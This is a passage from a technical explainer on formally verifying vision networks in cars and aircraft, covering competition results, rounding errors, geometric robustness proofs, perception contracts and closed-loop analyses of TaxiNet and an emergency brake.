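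The vision transformers are even smaller relative to those in practical use, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. ViT-Base, a common full-size version, has 12 layers and about 86 million parameters. The small transformers classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. Despite their small size, α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 instances unsolved.

The difficulty of a proof depends mainly on how many ReLUs can change sign, and that number can be small even in a very large network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for VGG16, which has 138 million parameters and takes photographs of normal size. Some of these properties allow only one pixel to change, which can affect at most 576 of the roughly 3.2 million neurons in the first layer. The remaining neurons in that layer keep a fixed value, so the verifier doesn't have to consider alternatives for them. Other properties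 allow all 150,528 input numbers to change. The benchmark's description doesn't give the size of these changes, but if ε is small enough, few ReLUs can change sign.

Traffic signs are more relevant to driving, but no tool proved any property of the networks that classify them. The benchmark's networks use only +1 and −1 as weights for most calculations, which suits small onboard computers. The most accurate network classifies 96.45 per cent of German signs correctly. The designers chose three images and five sizes of pixel change for each of three networks, making 45 combinations. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them, and the other nine have been neither proved nor disproved.

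The competition's largest inputs, with 1.2 million numbers each, are in a benchmark from the aerospace company Collins. Four tools found counterexamples to all six of its properties, so the benchmark provides no evidence that proofs work at that size. MetaRoom's pixel ranges come from tiny camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, so they belong with the changes of viewpoint in the next section.

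### When the deployed code breaks the proof

Many proofs treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In the hand-worked example, y never exceeds 0.2 in exact arithmetic. For the inputs 0.6 and 0.5, a program that uses standard 64-bit numbers computes x1 + x2 − 1 as 0.10000000000000009 and y as 0.20000000000000007. A second program that subtracts 1 from x2 before adding x1 gets 0.19999999999999996 for y. The first program therefore violates a bound that holds in exact arithmetic, while the second satisfies it at this input.

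Such a small error matters only when a proof leaves almost no margin. If y must stay below 0.3, the true maximum of 0.2 leaves a margin of 0.1, which is far larger than the rounding error. Image networks perform millions of operations, often with less precise 32-bit numbers, so their errors can be larger. The verifier also rounds when it calculates its bounds.

PyRAT, the French tool that came third in 2026, takes floating-point rounding into account. Its developers claimed floating-point soundness without qualification in the previous contest's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026 they limited the claim to ordinary processors, although the tool can also use graphics processors for large networks.

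Verifiers can also contain programming errors. Tobler and colleagues found some in a published program that certifies outputs by calculating L. In a network for handwritten digits, they repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which barely changes the network's true L. A bug made the program calculate a value of L that was far too small. The program certified the network as correct and robust on 98.42 per cent of 10,000 test images, but the team constructed counterexamples for 8,682 of them.

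Separately, rounding made the program calculate L = 0 for networks with very small weights, which would mean that no change to an image could affect the output. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that uses exact fractions, and proved its code correct with a program verifier. They acknowledge that some floating-point problems remain.

Rounding also makes competitions difficult to judge. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that met the specification's limits only within a tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the altered image must lie exactly within the perturbation set, and the organisers run it through a fixed version of a reference program. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, they accept the counterexample. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001,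 the tool still gets full points, but the result can't count against another tool that claims a proof.

If the reference program computed the two-pixel example in 64-bit arithmetic, the order in which it added the numbers would determine whether these rules treated the inputs 0.6 and 0.5 as refuting "y is at most 0.2" or as a borderline case. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because no test run on one program can settle such cases for all others.

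Wrong proofs are harder to detect than wrong counterexamples. The organisers can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but if a tool declares a property proven and nobody finds a counterexample, they usually can't tell whether the tool is right. SoundnessBench addresses this problem. Some of its 60 instances contain a deliberately hidden counterexample that standard attack algorithms have difficulty finding, so a tool that declares the property proven in one of these instances is unsound.

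α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples in SoundnessBench and proved 14 properties. It received a penalty on the remaining instance, for which no tool gave an accepted answer. PyRAT found only seven counterexamples but received no penalty, while another tool, NeuralSAT, received eight. A penalty can mean a wrong verdict or a missing counterexample, so it doesn't by itself show that a tool is unsound. The networks in SoundnessBench contain only basic layers, and a good result there says little about transformers.

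That gap affects one of the competition's most striking results. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while the next best tool reported 123. The designers had removed images with easily found counterexamples, so the benchmark was unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT received ten penalties on two other benchmarks. The organisers hope to eventually require tools to write out each proof so that a separate program can check it.

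### What a collection of local proofs covers

One local proof covers far more images than any test could. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has up to 10^1466 altered versions in which each colour value changes by at most one brightness step, though they all look the same to a person. A moving car's camera takes its next image a tenth of a second later. By then, movement and sensor noise will usually have changed many pixels by more than one step, so the proof no longer applies even though the scene has hardly changed.

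Each proof covers one test image and its slightly altered copies, and guarantees nothing about other images. If the 10,000 test images were drawn at random from the images the system meets in operation, the 66 per cent found provably robust would estimate, to within about one percentage point, how often the network correctly classifies a new image and all its slightly altered copies. For any particular new image, a verifier can prove that the output is stable but not that it is correct, because the image has no label.

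Even when the label is correct for the original photograph, the proof assumes that it is also correct for every altered version. In low sun, a distant pedestrian may be only four brightness steps darker than the road behind. With ε = 2/255, the pedestrian can become two steps brighter and the road two steps darker, which makes the pedestrian invisible. A detector that passed this proof would have to report a pedestrian in an image that shows only empty road.

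## Proofs for changes in viewpoint, light and weather

Letting every pixel vary independently is a poor way to describe what happens when a camera moves. If a car has a camera with SMIRK's resolution of 752 × 480 pixels and a horizontal field of view of 50°, turning the car by 1° shifts the middle of the picture by about 14 pixels, slightly more than the width of a pedestrian 30 m away. Some pixels therefore switch between showing the pedestrian's coat and showing the road. If the coat has a brightness of 50 and the road 180, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, these pixels change by 130 steps. A perturbation set that includes the new image needs an ε of at least 130/255, or 0.51.

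No useful network can be proved robust to perturbations of that size around every test image. Once ε reaches 0.5, every pixel can become mid-grey, so the perturbation sets of all photographs contain the same plain grey image. A detector that was robust around every test image would have to give the same output for all of them. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that almost everything else in such a large set is noise that no camera would record.

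### One angle instead of a million pixel values

A geometric perturbation set varies a physical parameter instead of changing each colour value independently. SMIRK's image contains over a million colour values, but turning the camera varies only one parameter, the yaw angle ψ. If the scene stays the same, each angle produces one image.

Brightness is the simplest case. If the light adds the same amount b to every pixel, pixel i has the value xᵢ + b until it reaches the maximum pixel value. The low-sun pedestrian in the previous section could disappear when pixels changed independently, but stays four steps darker than the road when they all brighten by the same amount below that maximum.

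A turn is harder to describe because the picture content moves. For the pixel in column u, the program has to calculate which column u₀ of the original image it now shows. The formula that Durand and colleagues derive is equivalent to

u₀ = x_c + f · tan(ψ + arctan((u − x_c)/f))

where x_c is the middle column and f is the focal length in pixels, about 806 for the camera above. The arctangent gives the direction in which the pixel points, and the turn adds ψ to it. A similar formula gives the row. The result usually falls between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the four nearest. In a 1° turn, the picture shifts by 14 pixels in the middle but by about 17 at one edge, which is why sliding the whole image sideways doesn't reproduce the new view.

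### Enclosing a pixel between straight lines

The bound propagation methods in the previous section work best with linear limits, but a pixel's value can rise and fall irregularly as the camera turns. In one example from Durand and colleagues, a pixel in a picture of a traffic sign goes from black to white to grey over 10°.

For example, a pixel's value might rise steadily from 0.2 at 0° to 0.8 at 1°, then fall steadily to 0.6 at 2°. To enclose this curve, a program samples it at 0°, 0.5°, 1.5° and 2° and gets 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. Of all the lines that lie on or above these four samples, 0.4 + 0.2ψ is the closest to them on average. But at 1° the line is at 0.6 and the pixel is at 0.8, so the line is not yet a valid upper limit.

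The program corrects the line using a limit on how fast the pixel can change. The gap between this pixel and the line changes by at most 0.4 per degree, and no angle is more than half a degree from a sample, so the pixel can exceed the line by at most 0.2. Raising the line to 0.6 + 0.2ψ makes it a valid upper limit for every angle from 0° to 2°. The same procedure gives a lower limit, here 0.2 + 0.2ψ. The verifier receives such lines for all pixels, and using the same ψ in each excludes most of the noise.

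DeepG, a program from 2019, introduced this combination of sampling and correction for changes such as rotating or scaling a flat image. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, show that the best line always touches at least one sampled value, so a program can calculate it directly instead of calling a general optimiser. They also replace DeepG's step-by-step search for the correction with a calculation that a graphics processor can do in parallel, which makes their version up to 526 times faster. The extra speed also improves precision, because it lets the program divide the range of angles into shorter pieces.

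A later method, PWL, uses several lines per limit. For the invented pixel, the upper limits 0.2 + 0.6ψ and 1 − 0.2ψ together follow the curve exactly and halve the area between the upper and lower limits. However, these limits need a slower kind of verifier, which Cohen and colleagues say has difficulty with large networks.

### Camera movement in three dimensions

Durand and colleagues, who work at the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, extended PWL to a camera that moves in three dimensions. Their method relies on the homography, the mapping between two views of the same flat surface:

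H = K(R − t nᵀ/d)K⁻¹

K contains the focal length and the image centre, R is the camera's rotation, and t is its change of position. The vector n is the direction the surface faces, and d is the surface's distance from the camera. Because t appears only divided by d, moving the camera 10 cm when the surface is 10 m away has the same effect as moving it 1 m when the surface is 100 m away.

The correction step also needs the limit L on how fast a pixel can change. For each movement, Durand and colleagues show that the picture shifts fastest at one of a few angles or positions, which they can calculate. They can therefore derive L from the camera's geometry and the photograph's pixel values instead of estimating it from tests.

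They measured the speedup on flat rotations because the original PWL can't handle anything more complicated. For rotations of up to 5°, the average time to bound a small CIFAR-10 photograph fell by 89 per cent, from 910 to 99 seconds, while the area between the limits shrank by only about 1 per cent. For rotations of up to 20°, the time fell by 40 per cent and the area by 7 per cent.

The team then tried to prove that networks from the verification competition keep their correct output while the camera moves. They used 100 images from each of three datasets:

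| Camera movement | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilt to one side), 0–5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (tilt up or down), 0–5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (turn left or right), 0–5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forwards, 0–1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, 0–1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertically, 0–1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Roll only rotates the flat image, and sideways movement in this set-up only slants it. Developers often include such changes in the training data, which may explain the higher percentages. For the traffic signs, 178 proof attempts ran out of time.

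The percentages count proofs, and a missing proof doesn't establish that a camera movement would change the output, although Durand and colleagues interpret the results as a weakness of the networks. The verifier lets each pixel vary independently between its own limits, so it may find a violation in an image that no camera position produces. Handwritten digits also have no real camera, so the team chose a focal length that gave reasonable-looking changes. As a result, 5° in the table doesn't correspond to 5° for a camera on a car.

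Fewer proofs succeed as the range of movement grows. For images of digits under yaw, 76 per cent of attempted proofs succeeded for turns of up to 1°, 25 per cent for up to 5° and none for up to 10°. But a successful proof covers every angle in the range, including those that tests would skip. Several proofs and a confirmed counterexample could together locate one edge of a failure region, though only for one photograph and one kind of movement.

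The most realistic test used a network that decides whether a runway is visible, so that a pilot can continue or break off an approach. The proof succeeded for only 16 per cent of test images with movements of up to 10 cm, and for 1 per cent with rotations of up to 1°. From 50 m above the runway, moving 10 cm sideways shifts a point on the ground that appears 100 pixels below the horizon by only 0.2 pixels. The developers hadn't trained the network for robustness. Either it reacts to changes that people can't see, or the limits are too loose to prove that it doesn't.

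### Where the flat-surface assumption fails

These proofs assume that the relevant part of the scene is flat, that nothing blocks the view of it, and that the engineer knows how the lens distorts the image. A traffic sign, a road marking or a runway roughly fits this description, but a pedestrian standing in front of a parked van doesn't. When the camera moves a metre to the side, the pedestrian shifts further in the image than the van, revealing part of the van that the original photograph doesn't show. If the camera only rotates (t = 0), the surface drops out of the formula, and the mapping holds for scenes of any shape.

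Even a rotation brings new scenery in at the edge of the image, and the program has to fill in pixels for it, usually black ones. For CIFAR-10 photographs rotated by up to 2.5°, Durand and colleagues could verify 34 per cent of cases with a black border and 42 per cent with a border that mirrored the image content. The choice of filling made no difference for the traffic signs.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) removes the restriction that the whole image changes in the same way. Its method divides the scene into objects, bounds each object's movement separately and combines the layers. At each pixel, an object with opacity α contributes α times its own colour and lets through 1 − α times the colour behind it. Bounding a 100 × 100 pixel image took 4 to 26 seconds. The scenes come from simple simulated control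 problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, where the objects are easy to separate.

A three-dimensional scene model can handle depth as well. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) uses Gaussian splats, which represent a scene as soft coloured blobs fitted to ordinary photographs. It computes limits for every pixel over a continuous range of camera positions, so a verifier could prove, for example, that no object comes into view as the camera turns through a given angle. If either of two blobs could be in front within that range, the limits have to allow for both orders, which makes them looser.

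### Seventy-six images between test and proof

Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, studied objects that appear in the scene. Their network locates 23 fixed points on a parked aeroplane, and a second program uses these points to calculate the aeroplane's position and orientation relative to the camera. The original images have 1920 × 1200 pixels, but the network receives 64 × 64 versions. It produces a heatmap for each point, and the pixel with the highest value is the predicted location.

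Luo and Liu made the perturbation sets by pasting people, vehicles and other airport objects into 200 images. With one added object, a set consists of the original image, the altered image and every blend of the two, as if the object were gradually fading in. The set doesn't include images with the object in a different position, such as the same person standing a metre further to the left.

The verifier computes a range that contains every heatmap the network can produce for the set. It then searches this range for a combination of highest points that would make the errors in the 23 locations too large. Earlier methods gave each location its own fixed tolerance. Luo and Liu set a joint limit, so a larger error at one location is acceptable if the others compensate. If the search finds no violation, the property holds for the whole set. If it finds one, the result is unknown, because the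 range also contains heatmaps that the network never produces.

These are the results for one added object that doesn't touch the aeroplane:

| Permitted error in orientation and position | Original images within the limit | Images that passed 100 random tests | Images with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° and 4 m | 200 | 200 | 199 |
| 5° and 2 m | 198 | 198 | 196 |
| 2° and 0.8 m | 190 | 190 | 136 |
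| 1° and 0.4 m | 97 | 86 | 10 |

Along one of the three axes, the permitted position error is five times as large. The older method proved 95 cases at the loosest limit and none at the stricter limits.

Only 97 of the original images, with no object added, gave acceptable results at the strictest limit. For each of these, Luo and Liu drew 100 random blends from the perturbation set and counted the image as passing if all 100 met the limit. Eleven images failed at least one test, so the property is false for them. The verifier proved the property for another 10. The remaining 76 passed every test, but the verifier did not prove the property for them.

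Luo and Liu attribute these 76 cases mainly to the verifier's overly wide range of heatmaps. That would explain why the number of proofs falls so steeply as the limit tightens, since the extra width prevents a proof only when the limit is tight. Some of the 76 could still contain a real violation, because by the zero-failure formula, 100 random tests without a failure support only the claim that less than about 3 per cent of the blends violate the limit. With a single object, the set is a line between two images, so any missed violations would have to lie in short stretches of that line.

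Results were worse when the objects covered part of the aeroplane. At the strictest limit, 74 of 97 images passed the tests, and the verifier found proofs for 6. With four objects and the loosest limit, all 126 images passed the tests, but the verifier found proofs for only 65.

Luo and Liu also varied the brightness of the whole image. For changes of up to two steps out of 255, they proved 198 of 200 cases at the loosest limit and 7 of 97 at the strictest. The difference in brightness between an overcast sky and low sun is far larger than two steps. Their method can describe a larger change with the same single parameter, but the computed range of heatmaps would be wider.

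### No formula for a pedestrian

All these proofs start from a labelled photograph, because no formula specifies which arrays of pixel values show a pedestrian. Mitra and colleagues describe the same difficulty for lane markings.

Engineers can instead require the error in a scene variable to stay within a limit. A scene variable is a quantity that describes the world rather than the image, such as the car's distance from the lane centre. A verifier can't check this requirement from the network alone, because the network's input is an image and doesn't include the true distance. The proof also needs a model of which images can occur at each distance.

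Such a model is hard to write for weather. A simple formula for uniform fog keeps a share e^(−βD) of each pixel's original value and replaces the rest with grey, where D is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. With β = 0.03 per metre, a coat and a pair of trousers that differ by 100 brightness steps in clear air differ by 41 steps at 30 m. A verifier could treat β much like a yaw angle if it had the distance for every pixel. But real fog is patchy and scatters headlamp light. Falling snow would need a position, size and blur for every flake, and snow also settles on the road and the lens. For an unknown object, such as a mattress fallen off a lorry, engineers can't list the parameters in advance.

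### Proofs about a model of the world

Researchers have proposed learning the missing model from data. A generative model is a network that turns a few numbers into a realistic image. Engineers can join it to the perception network and verify the two as one larger network whose only inputs are those numbers. Researchers have done this for taxiing aircraft. The proof covers every image the generator can produce. Estornell and colleagues object that these images may not include everything the camera could record, so the result may not be a true outer limit.

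Another method, described by Mitra and colleagues, starts with a model of a perfect sensor and uses real recordings to learn only the disturbances, which are the ways actual readings differ from that model. A generative model reproduces harmless noise such as blur. For more damaging effects, such as laser beams that reflect away from the sensor, a classifier predicts which parts of the reading to alter. The resulting guarantee is meaningful only if the learned noise matches real conditions.

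Engineers can also build the scene by hand, for instance from triangles, and calculate the image from each camera position. Mitra and colleagues describe one method, which groups all positions that give exactly the same image, so that the verifier runs the network only once per group. The number of groups can be enormous, and the largest scenes, with up to 800 triangle edges, took about an hour. A later version works with ranges of images instead and can handle much larger problems.

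Each proof is about the model, and it applies to the road only to the extent that the model includes what the camera records there. For the pedestrian in low sun, a verifier could in principle find the exact sun heights at which a detector fails in a rendered scene. Like the results of simulated tests, however, this answer would depend on how well the renderer reproduces glare and reflections.

One advantage of an explicit model is that engineers can compare it with photographs of the same scene. *QuantileGS* (2026) sets statistical limits on the colour errors of Gaussian-splat images. But such limits are not easy to combine with a proof. If a limit held for 95 per cent of the pixels in an image of SMIRK's size, about 18,000 pixels would lie outside it, so the proof would not cover the real image.

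## Proofs about the whole vehicle with a simplified model of perception

A vehicle can tolerate some perception errors. Suppose a car is travelling at 70 km/h and taking ten images a second when a pedestrian steps into its lane 30 m ahead. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 23.6 m to stop, and it covers 1.9 m between images. If the detector finds the pedestrian in the first image, the car stops 6.4 m short of her. If it misses her twice and finds her in the third image, the car stops 2.5 m short. If it misses her three times and finds her in the fourth, the car stops only half a metre short, which would violate a requirement to stay at least 1 m away.

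For this encounter, an engineer only needs to prove that the detector never misses a pedestrian three times in a row, not that it never misses one at all. Closed-loop proofs make use of this weaker requirement. They concern the vehicle's path rather than single outputs, so they have to cover the whole loop.

Engineers can describe the controller and the vehicle's motion with equations and use existing tools to prove properties of both. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 benchmarks. The controllers are neural networks, but they receive quantities such as speed and distance directly instead of camera images. The cruise control network has only five layers of 20 neurons. To include a camera, researchers replace it and the vision network with a simpler model that maps the vehicle's true state directly to what the network might output.

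Several of these studies use TaxiNet, the vision network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet takes a 360 × 200 pixel colour image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. Boeing's main safety requirement is that the aircraft never leaves the taxiway, which means staying within 8 m of the centre line. The aircraft must also never turn more than 35° away from the line. TaxiNet's average error on 11,108 test images was about 1.2 m in position and 7.9° in heading. These averages don't show whether the aircraft would stay on the taxiway, because that depends on when the errors occur and how the controller reacts.

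### A Markov chain built from a table of errors

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replace the camera and TaxiNet with a table of how often the network is wrong. They divide the aircraft's position into five ranges and its heading into three, then count what the network reports for the test images in each range. Such a table is called a confusion matrix. This is the one for heading:

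| True heading | Images | Reported as left | Reported as straight | Reported as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The percentages become the transition probabilities of a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. In each step, the model draws a reported position and heading at random from the tables. The controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right, and the aircraft moves to a new range or violates a requirement. A program called a probabilistic model checker adds up the probabilities of all sequences that end in a violation.

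One such sequence starts with the aircraft on the centre line and heading straight. The published tables give a 26.6 per cent chance that the controller wrongly turns right, mostly because TaxiNet reports a heading to the left. The aircraft is then right of the centre line and pointing further right. The controller has a 19.9 per cent chance of going straight instead of turning back, which takes the aircraft to the outermost range. It then has a 17.2 per cent chance of going straight again, which takes the aircraft off the taxiway. The whole sequence therefore has a probability of about 0.9 per cent. The matching sequence on the left side is more than a hundred times less likely, because TaxiNet is seldom wrong when the aircraft is heading left. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the position of the camera may explain the difference.

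The method guarantees a probability of violation if the tables and the model of the aircraft's movement are right. The calculation takes less than a tenth of a second for a horizon of 30 steps. The method can also be used to measure the benefit of a change to the system. The team tried a check that rejects an image if certain neurons have suspicious values. The check rejected 18 per cent of the test images. With the tables for the remaining images, the probability of leaving the taxiway in three steps fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per cent.

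The tables are only estimates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the result. This took far longer, and within a two-hour limit they could cover only three movements of the aircraft. Even this required leaving out every type of error that never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet never reported a heading to the left as one to the right. By the zero-failure formula, however, 2,101 images without this error support only the claim that its rate is below about 0.14 per cent. In the one case the team could calculate both ways, leaving out such errors made very little difference. The model also assumes that errors in position and heading are independent.

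### When one cause lasts for several images

The Markov chain draws a new error at every step. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 5 per cent of images and every miss is independent, the probability of three misses in a row is 0.05³, or 0.0125 per cent. If one cause persists for the whole approach, the probability can be as high as 5 per cent, which is 400 times as much. There are also cases in between:

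| How the misses arise | Miss rate per image | Three misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in every image | 5% | 0.0125% |
| Only in low sun, which affects 10% of approaches and causes a miss in half of their images | 5% | 1.25% |
| Only in glare that hides the pedestrian throughout, in 5% of approaches | 5% | 5% |

A confusion matrix would be the same in all three cases because it counts images regardless of their order. An engineer can distinguish the cases only with sequences of images from the same approach. In the braking example, the difference is between one violation in 8,000 encounters and one in 20.

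TaxiNet's errors have at least one cause that persists from image to image. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that its performance differs dramatically between bright and dark conditions. The light usually stays much the same while an aircraft taxies, so the extra errors in poor light would cluster in the same runs. An engineer could measure a separate confusion matrix for each lighting condition and use the one that matches each run. That would account for light, but dirt on the lens could still cause the same error in image after image, and the model would treat those errors as independent.

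### Contracts that limit the error

A perception contract uses limits instead of probabilities. For each true state s, it specifies which estimates ŝ the network may give, and the proof must show that the vehicle stays safe as long as every estimate is within these limits.

Take a simplified aircraft that ignores heading and removes half of its perceived distance from the centre line every second:

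s′ = s − ŝ/2

If ŝ is always within 2 m of s, as the contract requires, then |s′| is at most |s|/2 + 1. An aircraft that starts no more than 8 m from the centre line is within 5 m after one second and within 3.5 m after two, and the bound keeps shrinking towards 2 m. The aircraft therefore never leaves the taxiway. This one-line proof doesn't involve any images or network weights.

In this example, the proof would still work with a permitted error of 8 m. But a larger error can be less dangerous than a smaller one. If the aircraft is 8 m right of the centre line and the network reports 20 m, the error is 12 m, yet the controller steers the aircraft only to 2 m left of the line. If the network reports 1 m to the left instead, the error is 9 m and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Mitra and colleagues explain that a contract can account for this because its limits may vary with the true state.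 They add that a single limit for all states works in fairly constant surroundings but becomes too restrictive as conditions vary more.

Researchers construct a contract from recorded pairs of true and estimated states. On a real vehicle, measuring the true states requires extra instruments. The argument has two parts, which Mitra and colleagues call correctness and conformance. Correctness means that the vehicle is safe as long as the estimates stay within the contract. Engineers can prove correctness with established methods. Conformance means that the real network's estimates stay within the contract. In some studies, an optimisation program considers only contracts that make the vehicle safe and picks the one that best fits the recorded estimates.

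A verifier can't prove from the network alone that its estimates will meet the contract, so engineers measure how often recorded estimates do. If 3,000 randomly drawn images all comply, the rate of violations is below 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A one-minute landing approach at ten images a second produces 600 images. If the rate were 0.1 per cent and violations were independent, 45 per cent of approaches would include at least one estimate outside the contract. One such estimate might not cause an accident, but the proof would no longer apply to that approach.

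### Shrinking the conditions until landing is safe

Contracts also offer a way to search for safe operating conditions. Mitra and colleagues describe a study of automated landing that looked for safe ranges of ambient light and sun angle. The procedure works as follows:

1. Start with a wide set of conditions and construct a contract from the network's estimates in those conditions.
2. Calculate every path the aircraft could take if the estimates stayed within the contract.
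3. If all the paths are safe and the estimates conform to the contract, accept the set of conditions.
4. Otherwise, remove some of the conditions and begin again with the smaller set.

The search must always keep at least one condition in which the system is known to work, or it might end with nothing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the proof succeeds only if the estimated height is never more than 5 m off. Across sun angles from 0° to 60°, the largest recorded error is 12 m, so the proof fails. Excluding angles below 10° reduces the largest recorded error to 7 m, which is still too large. Excluding angles below 15° reduces it to 4 m, so the procedure accepts the range from 15° to 60°.

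"Provably safe" here means safe for every sequence of estimates with errors of up to 5 m, including sequences that nobody has recorded and runs of errors in the same direction. In that respect a contract is stronger than a Markov chain with independent errors. But the 5 m limit on errors between 15° and 60° comes from recordings at particular angles, so the contract won't include any larger error that occurs only at angles between those recorded.

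The edge of the accepted range also isn't the edge of the failure region. Some landings with the sun below 15° might be safe, because the calculation may include paths the aircraft would never take. This kind of error is acceptable when writing an ODD, since it only makes the permitted conditions narrower than necessary.

### Assumptions derived without the network

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, calculate what any vision network would have to do to keep an aircraft safe. They start from the controller and the aircraft, whereas contracts and confusion matrices start from data about the network. They first check that the system is safe if perception is perfect. They then allow perception to output anything at any time, and a program works out which sequences of outputs prevent a safety violation.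 The result is an assumption about the network's output, written as a small diagram of states and permitted transitions.

In the coarsest version, position and heading have three ranges each, so there are nine possible reports. The aircraft starts near the centre line, heading straight. If a report makes the controller turn right, the aircraft ends up right of centre and heading right. From there, going straight would take it off the taxiway, and another right turn would exceed the permitted angle. The next report must therefore make the controller turn left. Three of the nine reports do so:

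- near the centre and heading right
- right of centre and heading straight
- right of centre and heading right

Only the last of these three reports is correct, but all three are safe. Păsăreanu and colleagues turn this into a requirement for the network. If an image shows the taxiway from a position between 2.7 and 8 m right of the centre line, with a heading of more than 11.66° to the right, the network must give one of the three reports. Developers can test the requirement on single labelled images, and Boeing was using such rules to help specify what the network should do.

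The assumptions are surprisingly small compared with the model of the controller and aircraft. In the coarsest version, the model has 99 states and the assumption has seven. In a version with 101 ranges of position and 303 possible reports, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and the calculation took 81.5 seconds on a laptop.

The guarantee holds for any network and any weather, even if errors are correlated, as long as the reports satisfy the assumption and the aircraft behaves like the model. But a real network may not satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues combined the assumption with TaxiNet's measured error rates and found that the probability that the network violates it at least once approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. A monitor that stops the aircraft whenever a report breaks the assumption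 would therefore almost certainly interrupt a long enough run.

The error rates in the paper give a 7.7 per cent chance of breaking the assumption within the first two reports. In the five-range Markov chain, the aircraft has about a 1 per cent chance of violating either requirement in its first two movements. Both calculations use the same 11,108 images. The results differ mainly because of the width of the ranges. With only three ranges, a single wrong turn puts the aircraft one movement away from leaving the taxiway. An engineer should therefore repeat such an analysis with finer ranges before drawing conclusions about the aircraft.

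### Proofs with generated images

The fourth approach keeps the vision network in the proof and replaces only the camera. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a generative network to produce a runway image from the aircraft's position and heading. Two more inputs cover other variation, such as whether the image shows a dash of the centre line or the gap between two dashes. The generator and the vision network together form a single network with only four inputs.

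The training data are 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane, all from one 200 m stretch of runway. To keep the proof manageable, Katz and colleagues used a small vision network that receives greyscale images of 8 × 16 pixels. Each image is 128 numbers, compared with 216,000 for the TaxiNet images above.

They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angles that the combined network could command for any generated image. They then used the equations of motion to find all the cells the aircraft could reach next. By repeating this step, they could follow every possible path at once.

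The proof shows that the aircraft stays on the runway wherever on it the aircraft starts, as long as its initial heading error is reasonably small. If its initial heading is within 10° of straight, it reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for cases where the aircraft starts near the edge and points outwards, and Katz and colleagues think it probably does leave the runway in those cases.

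Because the guarantee covers only generated images, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. This measure exposed a weaker generator that had left out large parts of the centre-line markings. But the comparison used the generator's own training images, so it doesn't show how well the generator represents a different runway, or the same one in rain. Extreme values of the two additional inputs often produced images with visible defects, so the team excluded those values from the proof, which removed 36 per cent of the combinations of these inputs. The exclusion is reasonable if no camera would record such images, but that is the team's judgement, and the proof can't confirm it.

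In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) addressed a different problem. The calculated set of reachable cells is larger than the true one because each step rounds the result up to whole cells, and the excess accumulates. Cai and colleagues joined two steps of the control cycle into one larger network and rounded only after the second. They also kept track of how steering depends on position. For the taxiing aircraft, this reduced the final region from 661 cells to 240.

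They then applied the method to an emergency brake that stops a car behind a stationary vehicle. Its generated images contain 24 times as many values as the runway images. The team divided distances of up to 60 m and speeds of up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. Simulations found collisions from 3,463 of them. For the other 6,537 cells, the number of proofs depended on how many control steps the team joined together:

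| Steps joined | Cells proven safe | Cells undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6,537 |
| 2 | 384 | 6,153 |
| 3 | 2,669 | 3,868 |

When it analysed one control step at a time, the method couldn't prove that even a car 60 m from the obstacle and barely moving was safe. A car at 0.3 m/s moves only 1.5 cm in a control step of 0.05 seconds, but each cell is 0.6 m long, and rounding to whole cells means the calculation has to allow for the car being anywhere in the next cell. Over many steps, this error adds up until the calculation can't rule out the car reaching the obstacle.

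Cai and colleagues also tried a slower controller, in which the brake responded 5 times a second instead of 20. The share of undecided cells fell from 38.7 to 3.5 per cent, but simulations found slightly more unsafe cells. An engineer who compares two designs by the number of proven cells could therefore choose the less safe one.

Estornell and colleagues calculate pixel limits from the movement of separate objects instead of using a learned generator. Their method can also feed these limits through a controller and the equations of motion. In the simple simulated tasks they studied, this produces a true outer limit on the future states.

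### Checking the model in new conditions

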